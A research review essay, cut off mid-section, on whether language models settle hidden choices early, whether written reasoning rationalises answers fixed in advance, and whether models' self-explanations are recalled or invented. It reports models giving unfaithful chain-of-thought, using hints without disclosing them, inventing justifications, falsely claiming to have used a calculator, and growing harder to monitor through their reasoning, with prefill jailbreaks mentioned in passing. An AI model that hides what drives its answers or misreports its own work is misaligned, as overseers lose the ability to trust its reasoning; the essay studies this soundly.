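Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model playing twenty questions doesn't settle on an object until it is asked to name one. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. This wouldn't happen if it had chosen one object at the start and was now reporting it. Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that still fit as existing in "superposition", with each answer removing some of them. They take no position on whether the network represents these objects internally.

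Take a game with four possible objects: a cherry, a strawberry, a lemon and a fire engine. The user asks whether the object is edible and then whether it is red. A program that decides late could draw each answer at random, in proportion to how many of the remaining objects fit it:

P(edible) = 3/4

P(red | edible) = 2/3

P("cherry" | edible, red) = 1/2

This program produces the game "yes, yes, cherry" with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. So does a program that picks one of the four objects at random beforehand and answers truthfully. Their probabilities also match for the other three objects, so you couldn't tell the programs apart from any number of finished games. You could tell them apart by repeating the last turn of a game, because after two yeses the program that chooses late outputs "strawberry" half the time, while one that picked the cherry beforehand outputs "cherry" every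 time.

With a real model, the result is harder to interpret. If it names different objects, it could have stored a shortlist, like "rabbit" and "habit", or it could be reporting a single stored object unreliably. If it names the same object every time, it could just have a strong favourite. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) openly asked Qwen3 4B for a number from 1 to 30, and it gave 17 about 79% of the probability it assigned to valid answers. Such a model would usually name 17 whether or not it had chosen in advance.

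### Do the "yes" probabilities add up to one?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a mathematical sign of a hidden choice. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. After a standard reply saying that the model had done so, they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate conversations for each number. If a model holds exactly one number x and answers truthfully, then

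Σ_i P("yes" to i) = Σ_i P(x = i) = 1

For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered no to almost every number, so their answers can't have been accurate reports of a number they held. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Only three models came within 0.2 of the right total: Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B with 1.195.

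But a sum of 1 doesn't show that a model has chosen. If the late program in the example is asked straight away whether its object is the cherry, it answers yes with probability 1/4. It does the same for each of the other objects, so its total is 1 even though it hasn't chosen one. GPT-4o's good total also looks like a coincidence, since it rose to 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and fell to 0.08 with twenty.

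GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so the model's activations up to that point must have been the same too, apart from rounding differences. It therefore can't have stored 7 in some trials and 6 in others. If it had stored 7 and reported it truthfully, it would have said yes to 7 every time and no to every other number.

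Huang, Sun and colleagues also had two models answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, after about 75 questions on average. They attribute this mainly to the model not storing an object. But it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. Many of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

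### Running the same game in two directions

With the randomness switched off, an experimenter can replay a conversation up to a certain point and then ask something different. *There is no one there*, a 2026 blog post, describes this test on a model from the French company Mistral. The model said that it had secretly chosen a number from 1 to 100. Its answer to the first question put the number above fifty, but when the conversation was replayed with a different first question, its answer put the number at fifty or below. The model had therefore not settled on a number that both answers truthfully described. The post reports the same kind of result for Claude Opus 4.6.

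Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, repeated such a test throughout whole games. The model secretly chose one of ten numbered options and answered questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which option the model had chosen. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns when the options were numbers and in 23% when they were named things. Its answer changed at least once in every game.

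They interpret this as a hidden goal that drifts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there may have been no goal to drift, because the question about the choice is new text and the model can produce a choice from it. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake researchers make when they treat a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

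To test this, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and inserted the reply "DONE". When later asked for their choice, both models spread their probability over the ten options. When the prompt instead named option 8 as the secret choice, they gave it a probability of about 99.9%, and their answers almost never changed during the game. When a choice was drawn at random from their own probabilities and written into the text, they followed it in about 99% of cases. The models can therefore stick to a secret choice reliably once it is in the text, so poor memory for the game doesn't explain the unstable answers.

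This evidence is stronger than a series of changing answers, but it mainly shows that the models hadn't made a different choice in each run. The text up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so a model could in principle have made the same choice there each time. Its later answers varied, which is evidence against this, unless the model stored the choice and then failed to report it.

### A choice needs somewhere to come from

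Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model given only the public conversation can't reliably host a game with a secret. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "_ a _ e", and both "cake" and "gate" still fit. If the player guesses "g", the host has to say no for "cake" and yes for "gate". But the public text is the same whichever word is the secret, so the model gives the same probabilities for its reply and can't be right for both.

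The key-value cache doesn't change this, because the model computes everything in the cache from that same text. But a model that always chose "gate" in this situation could play consistently without writing the word anywhere. The proof therefore rules out only unwritten secrets that vary between games with the same public text.

A commenter on *There is no one there* argues that models normally get their randomness from sampling tokens, which a model can't do when it has to choose silently. The model may therefore fail because it can't pick a number at random, even if it could easily store one. *Latent Introspection* showed that content experimenters add to the cache can affect later answers even though it appears nowhere in the text.

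A reasoning model can easily settle its choice early by writing it in private reasoning before it replies. The software samples that choice like any other text. But according to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces delete this reasoning between turns, so the model may choose "gate" and lose it before the next guess. It then has to make a new choice, even though it had already settled on one.

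They tested this by pausing each Hangman game after four turns and copying it. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five candidates, including the word the model had given in the first. To pass, the model had to keep the word out of the public conversation, confirm it when asked and reject the other four. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

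| Model | Public text only | All private reasoning kept | Short private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Four existing memory systems did no better than public text alone, because they are designed to recall the conversation rather than the model's private decisions. Results varied more when the models played a patient with a hidden illness. Private notes raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 18%. Without notes, Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness.

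Private reasoning can also make a late choice look like an early one. In another of Huang, Sun and colleagues' tests, a model has to think of four numbers and apply a series of steps to them without writing them down. If it makes no mistakes, the last number left always equals one it set aside earlier. Most models without written reasoning got matching numbers in fewer than 10% of trials, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150. However, the earlier replies were scripted and contained no numbers. DeepSeek-R1 could have invented all four at the end and worked through the steps in its reasoning, so its score doesn't show that it chose them when it was told to.

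### What the activations contain

The guessing games rely mostly on a model's answers, which may not reflect everything it represents. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) used activations to study a choice between two documents that support different answers. In a Qwen model, a probe could tell almost perfectly which document the model was answering from as it produced the answer (AUROC 0.994, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Probes at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response scored much lower.

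This fits the model settling its choice late, though the probes could also have missed an early preference. Other choices become readable sooner, such as the yes-or-no verdicts that Zhang and colleagues studied. But the model could have derived those verdicts from its written solution, which it can't do with an arbitrary secret.

Even when a model picks a number on request, its computation just before answering can affect the token after the next one. Huang and Liu changed one neuron in Qwen3 4B just before it answered, and its answer changed from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with "1", and the researchers had stopped changing the neuron before the model processed that digit, so the altered activations must have influenced the second digit through the cache. They had selected this prompt. With another prompt, the same change had some influence, but the answer stayed 17.

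Cywiński's *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", the model's middle layers gave it a high probability although it never appeared in the output. This shows that unwritten words can persist in a form that researchers can read. But the model had learned the secret word in training, so it didn't have to choose one while giving hints.

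Ordinary models may have a similar ability when the prompt names the word. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* bases the conclusion in its title on extending an earlier Anthropic experiment to 14 open models, which had to keep a given concept in mind while writing an unrelated sentence. This task is easier than the guessing game, though, because the model doesn't have to choose the concept.

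### Why a rhyme may be settled earlier than a secret number

When a model has to rhyme with "grab it", representing "rabbit" early helps it choose words that lead up to the rhyme, such as "like a starving". But a model asked to think of a number and say "Ready" doesn't benefit from choosing the number early, because it can write "Ready" whichever number it later names.

One hypothesis is that training therefore puts little pressure on a model to make a secret choice early, and next-token training might even discourage it. Suppose someone in a training text says "I've thought of a number" and later reveals 37. The earlier text doesn't reveal the number, so the model predicts best by spreading its probability over all the numbers people tend to choose. If it settled on 7 at that point, it would predict the text badly whenever the speaker had another number in mind.

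None of these experiments tested this explanation. A commenter on *There is no one there* suggests something similar, that models would learn to pick a number and remember it only if reinforcement learning rewarded them for it. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its later answers close to its first one, and the share of turns in which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. So training can make the answers steadier, but the model may have learned to favour the same options whenever someone asks, without storing a choice. To test the explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model on guessing games. In one copy's games, a word soon after the choice would depend on what the model chose. If the explanation is right, that copy should represent a particular object earlier than the other.

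### Is a set of open possibilities a plan?

If a model hasn't chosen a number at "Ready", you could still say that it has a plan with its decisions left open. One view in a 2023 online discussion was that the model's probabilities for all possible continuations are a plan, which becomes more definite with each word. For example, a model might continue "Once upon a" with "time" or, much less often, "horse". Writing "time" rules out most of the odd continuations and makes a fairy tale likely. Another participant accepted that the cache contains a lot of information that influences later words, but thought it misleading to call that a plan. The participants seemed to agree about how the model works and to disagree mainly about the word "plan".

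The same discussion compared the guessing game with a story, which can continue without further input. In the game, a player's questions can change which number the model names. A story becomes more like the game if a user gives new instructions every few sentences. The participants also considered a model that writes both sides of the game at temperature zero. Only one number can then come out, and one participant was willing to say that the model had chosen it by the time it wrote "Ready". But the text up to that point could determine the number even if the network had not yet represented it.

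Having a set of possible continuations shouldn't count as having a plan, because even a program that looks up each next word in a table has such a set. A model could plan part of a text, for example by representing "fairy tale" and choosing words to suit while the ending remains open. The late program in twenty questions has no plan for any particular object, since its answers depend on the whole set of objects that still fit.

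### Choosing the hidden story afterwards

The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes using late choices on purpose in interactive fiction. In such games, a model often starts with a hidden world and plot, and the player then does something that doesn't fit them. The model has to contradict itself, let the story drift or force the player back to the plot. *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* suggests replacing the hidden story instead. "Retcon" is short for retroactive continuity, the practice of giving earlier events in a story a new explanation. The method works as follows:

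1. Treat everything the player has seen, said or done as fixed.
2. Keep only loose assumptions about hidden facts, such as characters' motives and secrets.
3. At intervals, invent several hidden stories that would explain the text so far, and continue each one into a possible plot.
4. Choose the best by standards such as coherence, believable characters and how few coincidences it needs.
5. Reduce it to a short description of the world and its unresolved tensions.
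6. Discard the detailed plot and continue from the description.

The last step is meant to stop the model from treating every small event as a clue. If it kept the full plot, it might treat an accident, such as a character dropping a cup, as foreshadowing.

Gwern calls this "backwards" planning, but it differs from choosing words to reach a rhyme. The model invents an explanation for what it has already written, then uses that explanation to guide what it writes next. The explanation can therefore affect later text even though it played no part in producing the text it explains.

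Gwern knows of no one who has tried the method with language models. It would take a lot of computation, since in the extreme case the model would plan a whole new story for every turn. The method also has to limit what the model changes. A detective story isn't fair if the culprit changes after the player has examined the clues, so Gwern suggests making hidden facts harder to revise as the player sees more of their consequences.

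## Does written reasoning work backwards from an answer?

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may already represent an answer when it starts, and choose steps that lead there. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with a maths problem when the user had suggested an answer. This may involve a search similar to the one in Gwern's method, where a model looks for a hidden story that would explain the text so far.

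### A cosine to fit the answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4.

The attribution graph traces the 0.8 back to the user's answer:

1. The suggested answer activates features for "4".
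2. The 5 in the problem and Haiku's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5" activate features for "5", which activate others for dividing by 5.
3. Together with the features for "4", these activate features for 4/5 = 0.8.
4. Those features make "8" likely as the next digit.

Someone working forwards would find c = cos(23423) and then compute 5c. Haiku started from the result and solved 5c = 4 to get c = 0.8. In radians the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is close enough that a reader who checked it might not suspect anything.

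Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. To reach a suggested answer of 3, for instance, it would need a cosine of 0.6.

Haiku doesn't always fit its steps to a suggested answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and used that to get 0.8. It still did this when the user suggested other answers, though with some second-guessing. It wrote an "8" in both problems, but it did the calculation it described only for the square root.

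Without a suggested answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find cos(23423), but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a computation that their method misses. Even a guess could draw on how often different values occur, since the cosine of a random angle is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time, and between −0.1 and 0.1 only about 6% of the time.

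The researchers chose these three examples and had a clear idea beforehand of what they might find. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer, because the method holds attention fixed.

### Using a hint without mentioning it

Behavioural experiments can show how often models follow a suggestion without saying so, but not the steps by which they do it. According to Maar and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models the researchers had biased towards a wrong answer often justified it in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a similar test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which learn in training to write long reasoning before they answer.

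The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another put an answer in fake metadata. A more troubling hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave an answer, and left it to the model whether to use it.

When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

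The researchers then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, hoping that it would mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning. The rate of mentioning hints at first rose by 63% from its starting level on one set of questions and by 41% on another. It then levelled off at no more than 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

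A model that uses a hint without mentioning it hasn't necessarily reasoned backwards. In one example from Anthropic, Claude's reasoning abruptly switched from the correct answer to the hinted one without justification. The hint changed the answer, but the steps before the switch didn't lead to it. Made-up reasons for a wrong answer are better evidence of backward reasoning, because their content depends on the answer they support.

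### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A model might also settle on an answer early when nobody suggests one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a statement about sports is plausible.

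Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. From 500 training examples per task, they computed a vector w, the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average for those it answered "no". They used w as a probe, scoring each new question by how closely its activation pointed in the same direction. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B and measures the probe's performance by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns come from 50 correct answers per task, for which the researchers either replaced the reasoning with "..." or edited it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer.

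| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by editing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on anachronisms and social questions, where written reasoning barely changed accuracy. It did worst on logic, where reasoning helped most. The other four models' probes also did worst on logic, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.78. The answer to a logic question therefore seems to form partly while the model writes.

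The sports result looks odd because the answer was readable in advance, yet it changed half the time when the reasoning was replaced with dots. The dots may have confused the model. It got only 48% of these questions right after the dots, compared with 77.8% of the full set when the researchers asked for a direct answer.

On the anachronisms task, Gemma hardly needed its written reasoning, yet a few misleading edits to that reasoning overturned 70% of its correct answers. So a model can have an answer early and still change it, much as forcing it to write "a" instead of "an" can make it give up the noun "accountant".

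Cox and colleagues think the probes detect general concepts such as plausibility, which determine the answer to a particular question, rather than a feature that means "my answer will be yes". For the anachronism task, for example, "impossible" was one of the words most closely associated with the probe's direction.

### Steering the answer and watching the reasoning

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than adding equally large vectors in random directions, especially in the two largest models. The random vectors could also flip up to about half the answers, as you would expect if they disrupted a model so much that its answers were no better than chance.

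When the researchers steered a model towards a different answer, its written reasoning sometimes changed to support that answer. In one example, a model correctly rejected a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the statement. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but no longer matched the conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

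Cox and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In a random sample of 200 responses, it labelled 47 as having false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, like the Messi example, and 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, like the limes. It labelled 108 as having both faults, and such responses became more common as steering grew stronger. Steering therefore seems to have damaged the reasoning in many cases, rather than simply giving the model a new answer to justify. The labels are somewhat unreliable, as the classifier changed about one in five when it classified the responses again.

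The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". This could explain the limes example even if the model hadn't chosen an answer early. It can't explain the false claim about Messi, which came before the conclusion. But steering along a direction that represents plausibility could make each statement more favourable as the model writes it, even if the model isn't aiming for a particular answer. Cox and colleagues leave open whether steering changes an answer the model has already chosen. Steering only the reasoning tokens would help to resolve this.

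*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model started its response, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering the model changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and lengthened its reasoning. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new choice rather than giving reasons against it.

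### Easy questions and hard ones

If a model can answer a question in a single forward pass, its written reasoning may add little. If the question needs many steps, the model may have no answer to work back from until it has written some of those steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared these two situations in much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They took the easier questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

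Researchers tried to predict a model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning in three ways. A probe read the activations at all the tokens so far, a prompt made the model answer immediately, and a separate language model looked for an answer in the text. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the answer was apparent in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started at much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

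Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model seems confident of its answer but goes on writing as if it weren't. To measure this, they compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text-reading model changed as the reasoning went on:

performativity = |change in probe accuracy − change in text-reader accuracy|

For R1, the average was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the activations and the text became informative at nearly the same rate. Difficulty also reduced the mismatch for GPT-OSS, but far less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

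Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on MMLU therefore made little difference to the answers. But some of it reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even on harder benchmarks, about 32–67% of reasoning tokens came after the model's predicted answer had changed for the last time. This result doesn't fully support the title, because when a model checks a correct answer and keeps it, the last change also comes before the check, even though the check could have changed the answer.

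Early answers may be weaker in reasoning models than in ordinary instruction-tuned ones. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and steering had almost no effect on any task. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written steps. But using a single direction at one token may also be too simple a method for such models, since Boppana and colleagues' probes worked only when they combined information from many tokens.

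### Is the probe reading an answer or the next word?

A model often names several possible answers as it weighs them, so a probe used partway through its reasoning may detect the answer the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*).

They tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Written reasoning clearly mattered. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% right when it answered directly, which is no better than chance, and 51.1% with reasoning. Qwen3.5 4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles with reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, could not predict its answer better than chance.

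Han and colleagues then trained two probes on the activations just before Qwen3.5 4B first named a wrong candidate. One predicted the next candidate the model would name and was right 96.6% of the time, while the other predicted the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with the activations before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

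With Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions, they got the opposite result. A probe predicted the model's final answer much better than it predicted the next option the model would mention. Before the model had referred to any option, the probe was 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions itself.

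This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers to MMLU questions are often present early. But Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe all at once, so they can't say why the two results differ. They also caution that being able to read the final answer doesn't show when the model committed to it.

Written reasoning can leave out a strong influence on the answer even when the task is hard enough to require it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports an example from difficult medical diagnoses. The patient's sex strongly influenced the models' answers, but the models almost never mentioned this in their reasoning. This is a counterexample to Anthropic's earlier suggestion that models might be unable to avoid mentioning what influenced them on such tasks. A model that does this may still work forwards from the symptoms to a diagnosis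 while omitting one of the causes of its answer.

### More reasoning without writing

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could read the largest DeepSeek model's answers early in its reasoning, while the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter version became readable mostly in the second half. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since surpassed, could answer about half of the questions that typically take a person about three minutes, without written reasoning. For frontier models, that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

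Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes of this improvement at OpenAI. One is lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 27 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Base models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and so do models with certain changes to their design. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models improve, though they call both measures imperfect.

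In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. Looping allows more computation before each token, so the model can take more steps that never appear in the text.

As models become able to solve more problems without written reasoning, they may more often have an answer before they start writing. This work measures what models can do without written reasoning. It doesn't directly test whether they have an answer before they write, because a model that could answer immediately might still work the problem out in writing.

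Training may be able to counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more useful for predicting their behaviour, and links this to more faithful reasoning. It's unclear how well the gains would last through further training, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

### Is rationalising a kind of planning?

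Maar and colleagues argue that rationalising a suggested answer is planning, both forward and backward. The cosine problem illustrates the backward part. Haiku chose 0.8 because multiplying it by 5 gives the suggested answer, 4, and it had to divide to get from 4 to 0.8. The forward part is less impressive, since the user had supplied the goal and Haiku only had to read it. Under Nainani and colleagues' rules, this would be a "can't say" case. On Cox and colleagues' questions, the model had to work out the answer itself, but it's less certain that this answer shaped the steps.

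Maar and colleagues' argument doesn't cover every case where a model follows a hint. If the reasoning supports one answer and the model then switches to the hinted one, the hint has affected the answer without any backward planning. A hint could also bias the steps one at a time. After a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer, a model might recall more facts about fish and cancer, and these could lead to the hinted answer even if the model didn't choose any of them for that purpose.

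Researchers could adapt Maar and colleagues' regeneration test to separate some of these cases. They would delete the hint and the final answer, keep the reasoning, and have the model continue from there. If the model reached the hinted answer more often than it did from reasoning written without a hint, the reasoning itself must favour that answer. To show that the model had worked backwards from the answer, researchers would still need an intermediate step like the 0.8, or an experiment that changes the model's activations.

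Written reasoning can therefore involve both planning ahead and explaining afterwards. If the answer has already formed in the activations before the model writes its reasoning, the reasoning can't be how the model found it, even though the reasoning comes first in the text. The model can be writing towards that answer while giving a made-up account of where it came from.

Such reasoning can still change the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The model takes its own steps as input before it gives its final answer, and in Cox and colleagues' experiments, misleading edits to those steps overturned up to 78% of correct answers on anachronisms. A model that starts out justifying one answer could therefore write a step that leads it to another.

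## When a model explains its intention, does it recall or invent it?

An explanation that a model writes after its answer could still be accurate, because the activations that led to the answer remain in the cache. The model could use them to recall why it gave that answer, or it could make up a reason that fits the finished text.

### Describing the schoolbook method

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method seems to be invented. Lindsey and colleagues traced the two paths that it really used:

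- **Rough size:** features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activate a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The first step in Haiku's explanation, 6 + 9 = 15, loosely matches the last-digit path, but nothing in the attribution graph corresponds to carrying the 1. The same features produced 95 in the conversation where the researchers asked for the explanation, so Haiku hadn't switched to the schoolbook method there. The researchers didn't trace how Haiku produced the explanation.

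They suggest that a model learns to do a task through one process and to describe it through another. Training changes the parameters to improve the model's predictions, which can produce a method that nobody has described. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which were written by people who carried the 1. Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the model's own computation.

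Haiku also uses the last-digit feature in text that contains no explanation. *Polymer*, a scientific journal, began in 1960, so its volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Haiku uses the feature for 6 + 9 to help predict that year in a citation. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. A model can learn to add from citations like this without learning anything about its own method.

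*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a broader reason to expect that models invent their explanations. People wrote most of the training text, and a model's own activations may be a poor guide to what those people will say about their minds. Similarly, examining your own mental imagery would help only a little if you had to guess how a stranger on Reddit would describe theirs. The essay also argues that a model has no obvious reason to treat the word "I" in a text as referring to itself.

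A chatbot could still benefit from checking whether it chose the words in its reply. Users can sometimes write the start of the reply themselves, which is called a prefill, to get the chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A chatbot that recognises the prefill can then refuse the request.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models use their earlier activations to recognise a prefill, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The conversation went as follows:

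1. The user shows Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word it thinks of.
2. The experimenter fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply.
3. The user asks whether Claude meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Claude usually says that the reply "bread" was an accident. This alone doesn't show that Claude recalls anything, since anyone who reads the conversation can see that the reply is odd.

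In another version, Lindsey also added a vector for the filled-in word to Claude's activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the reply. For "bread", the vector was

v = (activation for "Tell me about bread") − (average activation for "Tell me about …" with 100 other words)

with each activation taken just before the model would start its response. The vector therefore comes from a point where Claude is about to talk about bread. With this vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed to have meant it.

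The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and tested the vector at a range of layers and five strengths. Another Claude model judged whether each response disowned the word. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, as well as versions trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

The paper plots the rates but doesn't give the numbers. It compares models by each one's largest drop across all layers and strengths, which probably overstates the typical effect. But it measures the drop against the control with the fewest disowned words, which makes the comparison stricter.

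One control used the vector for a random other word, to check that the effect depended on the vector matching the reply. Another added the matching vector only after the reply, at the tokens of the user's question, which had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the vector had overwritten the sentence. In a related test with vectors added at moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name the added concept when asked for its thoughts and still copy the sentence word for word.

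### A real check and an invented reason

The conversation's text is the same with and without the vector, so Claude's verdict must depend partly on activations from before "bread" appeared. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply with what the model had earlier been likely to say. A narrow comparison like this would be enough to produce the verdict, even if Claude had no general ability to observe its own thoughts.

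When Claude accepted a word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. Claude invented these explanations, since the experimenter had chosen both the word and the vector. In one of the paper's examples, Claude confidently stated a plausible link to the sentence. In the "bread" example, its explanation was so strange that Claude then backed away from it. The same reply can thus contain both a verdict that depends on an earlier internal state and a made-up explanation.

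The verdict was also false, since Claude hadn't chosen the word. A report about intentions based on earlier activations is accurate only if those activations reflect what produced the words.

It's less clear that the vector created anything like an intention. Lindsey added it throughout the sentence, so it may have made the whole sentence seem related to bread. Claude could then have worked out afresh what word the sentence brings to mind and found "bread" a natural answer. Claude would still be using earlier activations, but it wouldn't be recalling a choice. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between working out the reply again and reading a stored prediction.

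### Checking an answer against the question

In a follow-up study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar check in an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", each paired with a more specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model had to answer and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

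The researchers left the answer unchanged but replaced the cached activations for the user's request with those from its partner. They could do this as late as the moment when the model began to assess its answer. They tried it in two situations:

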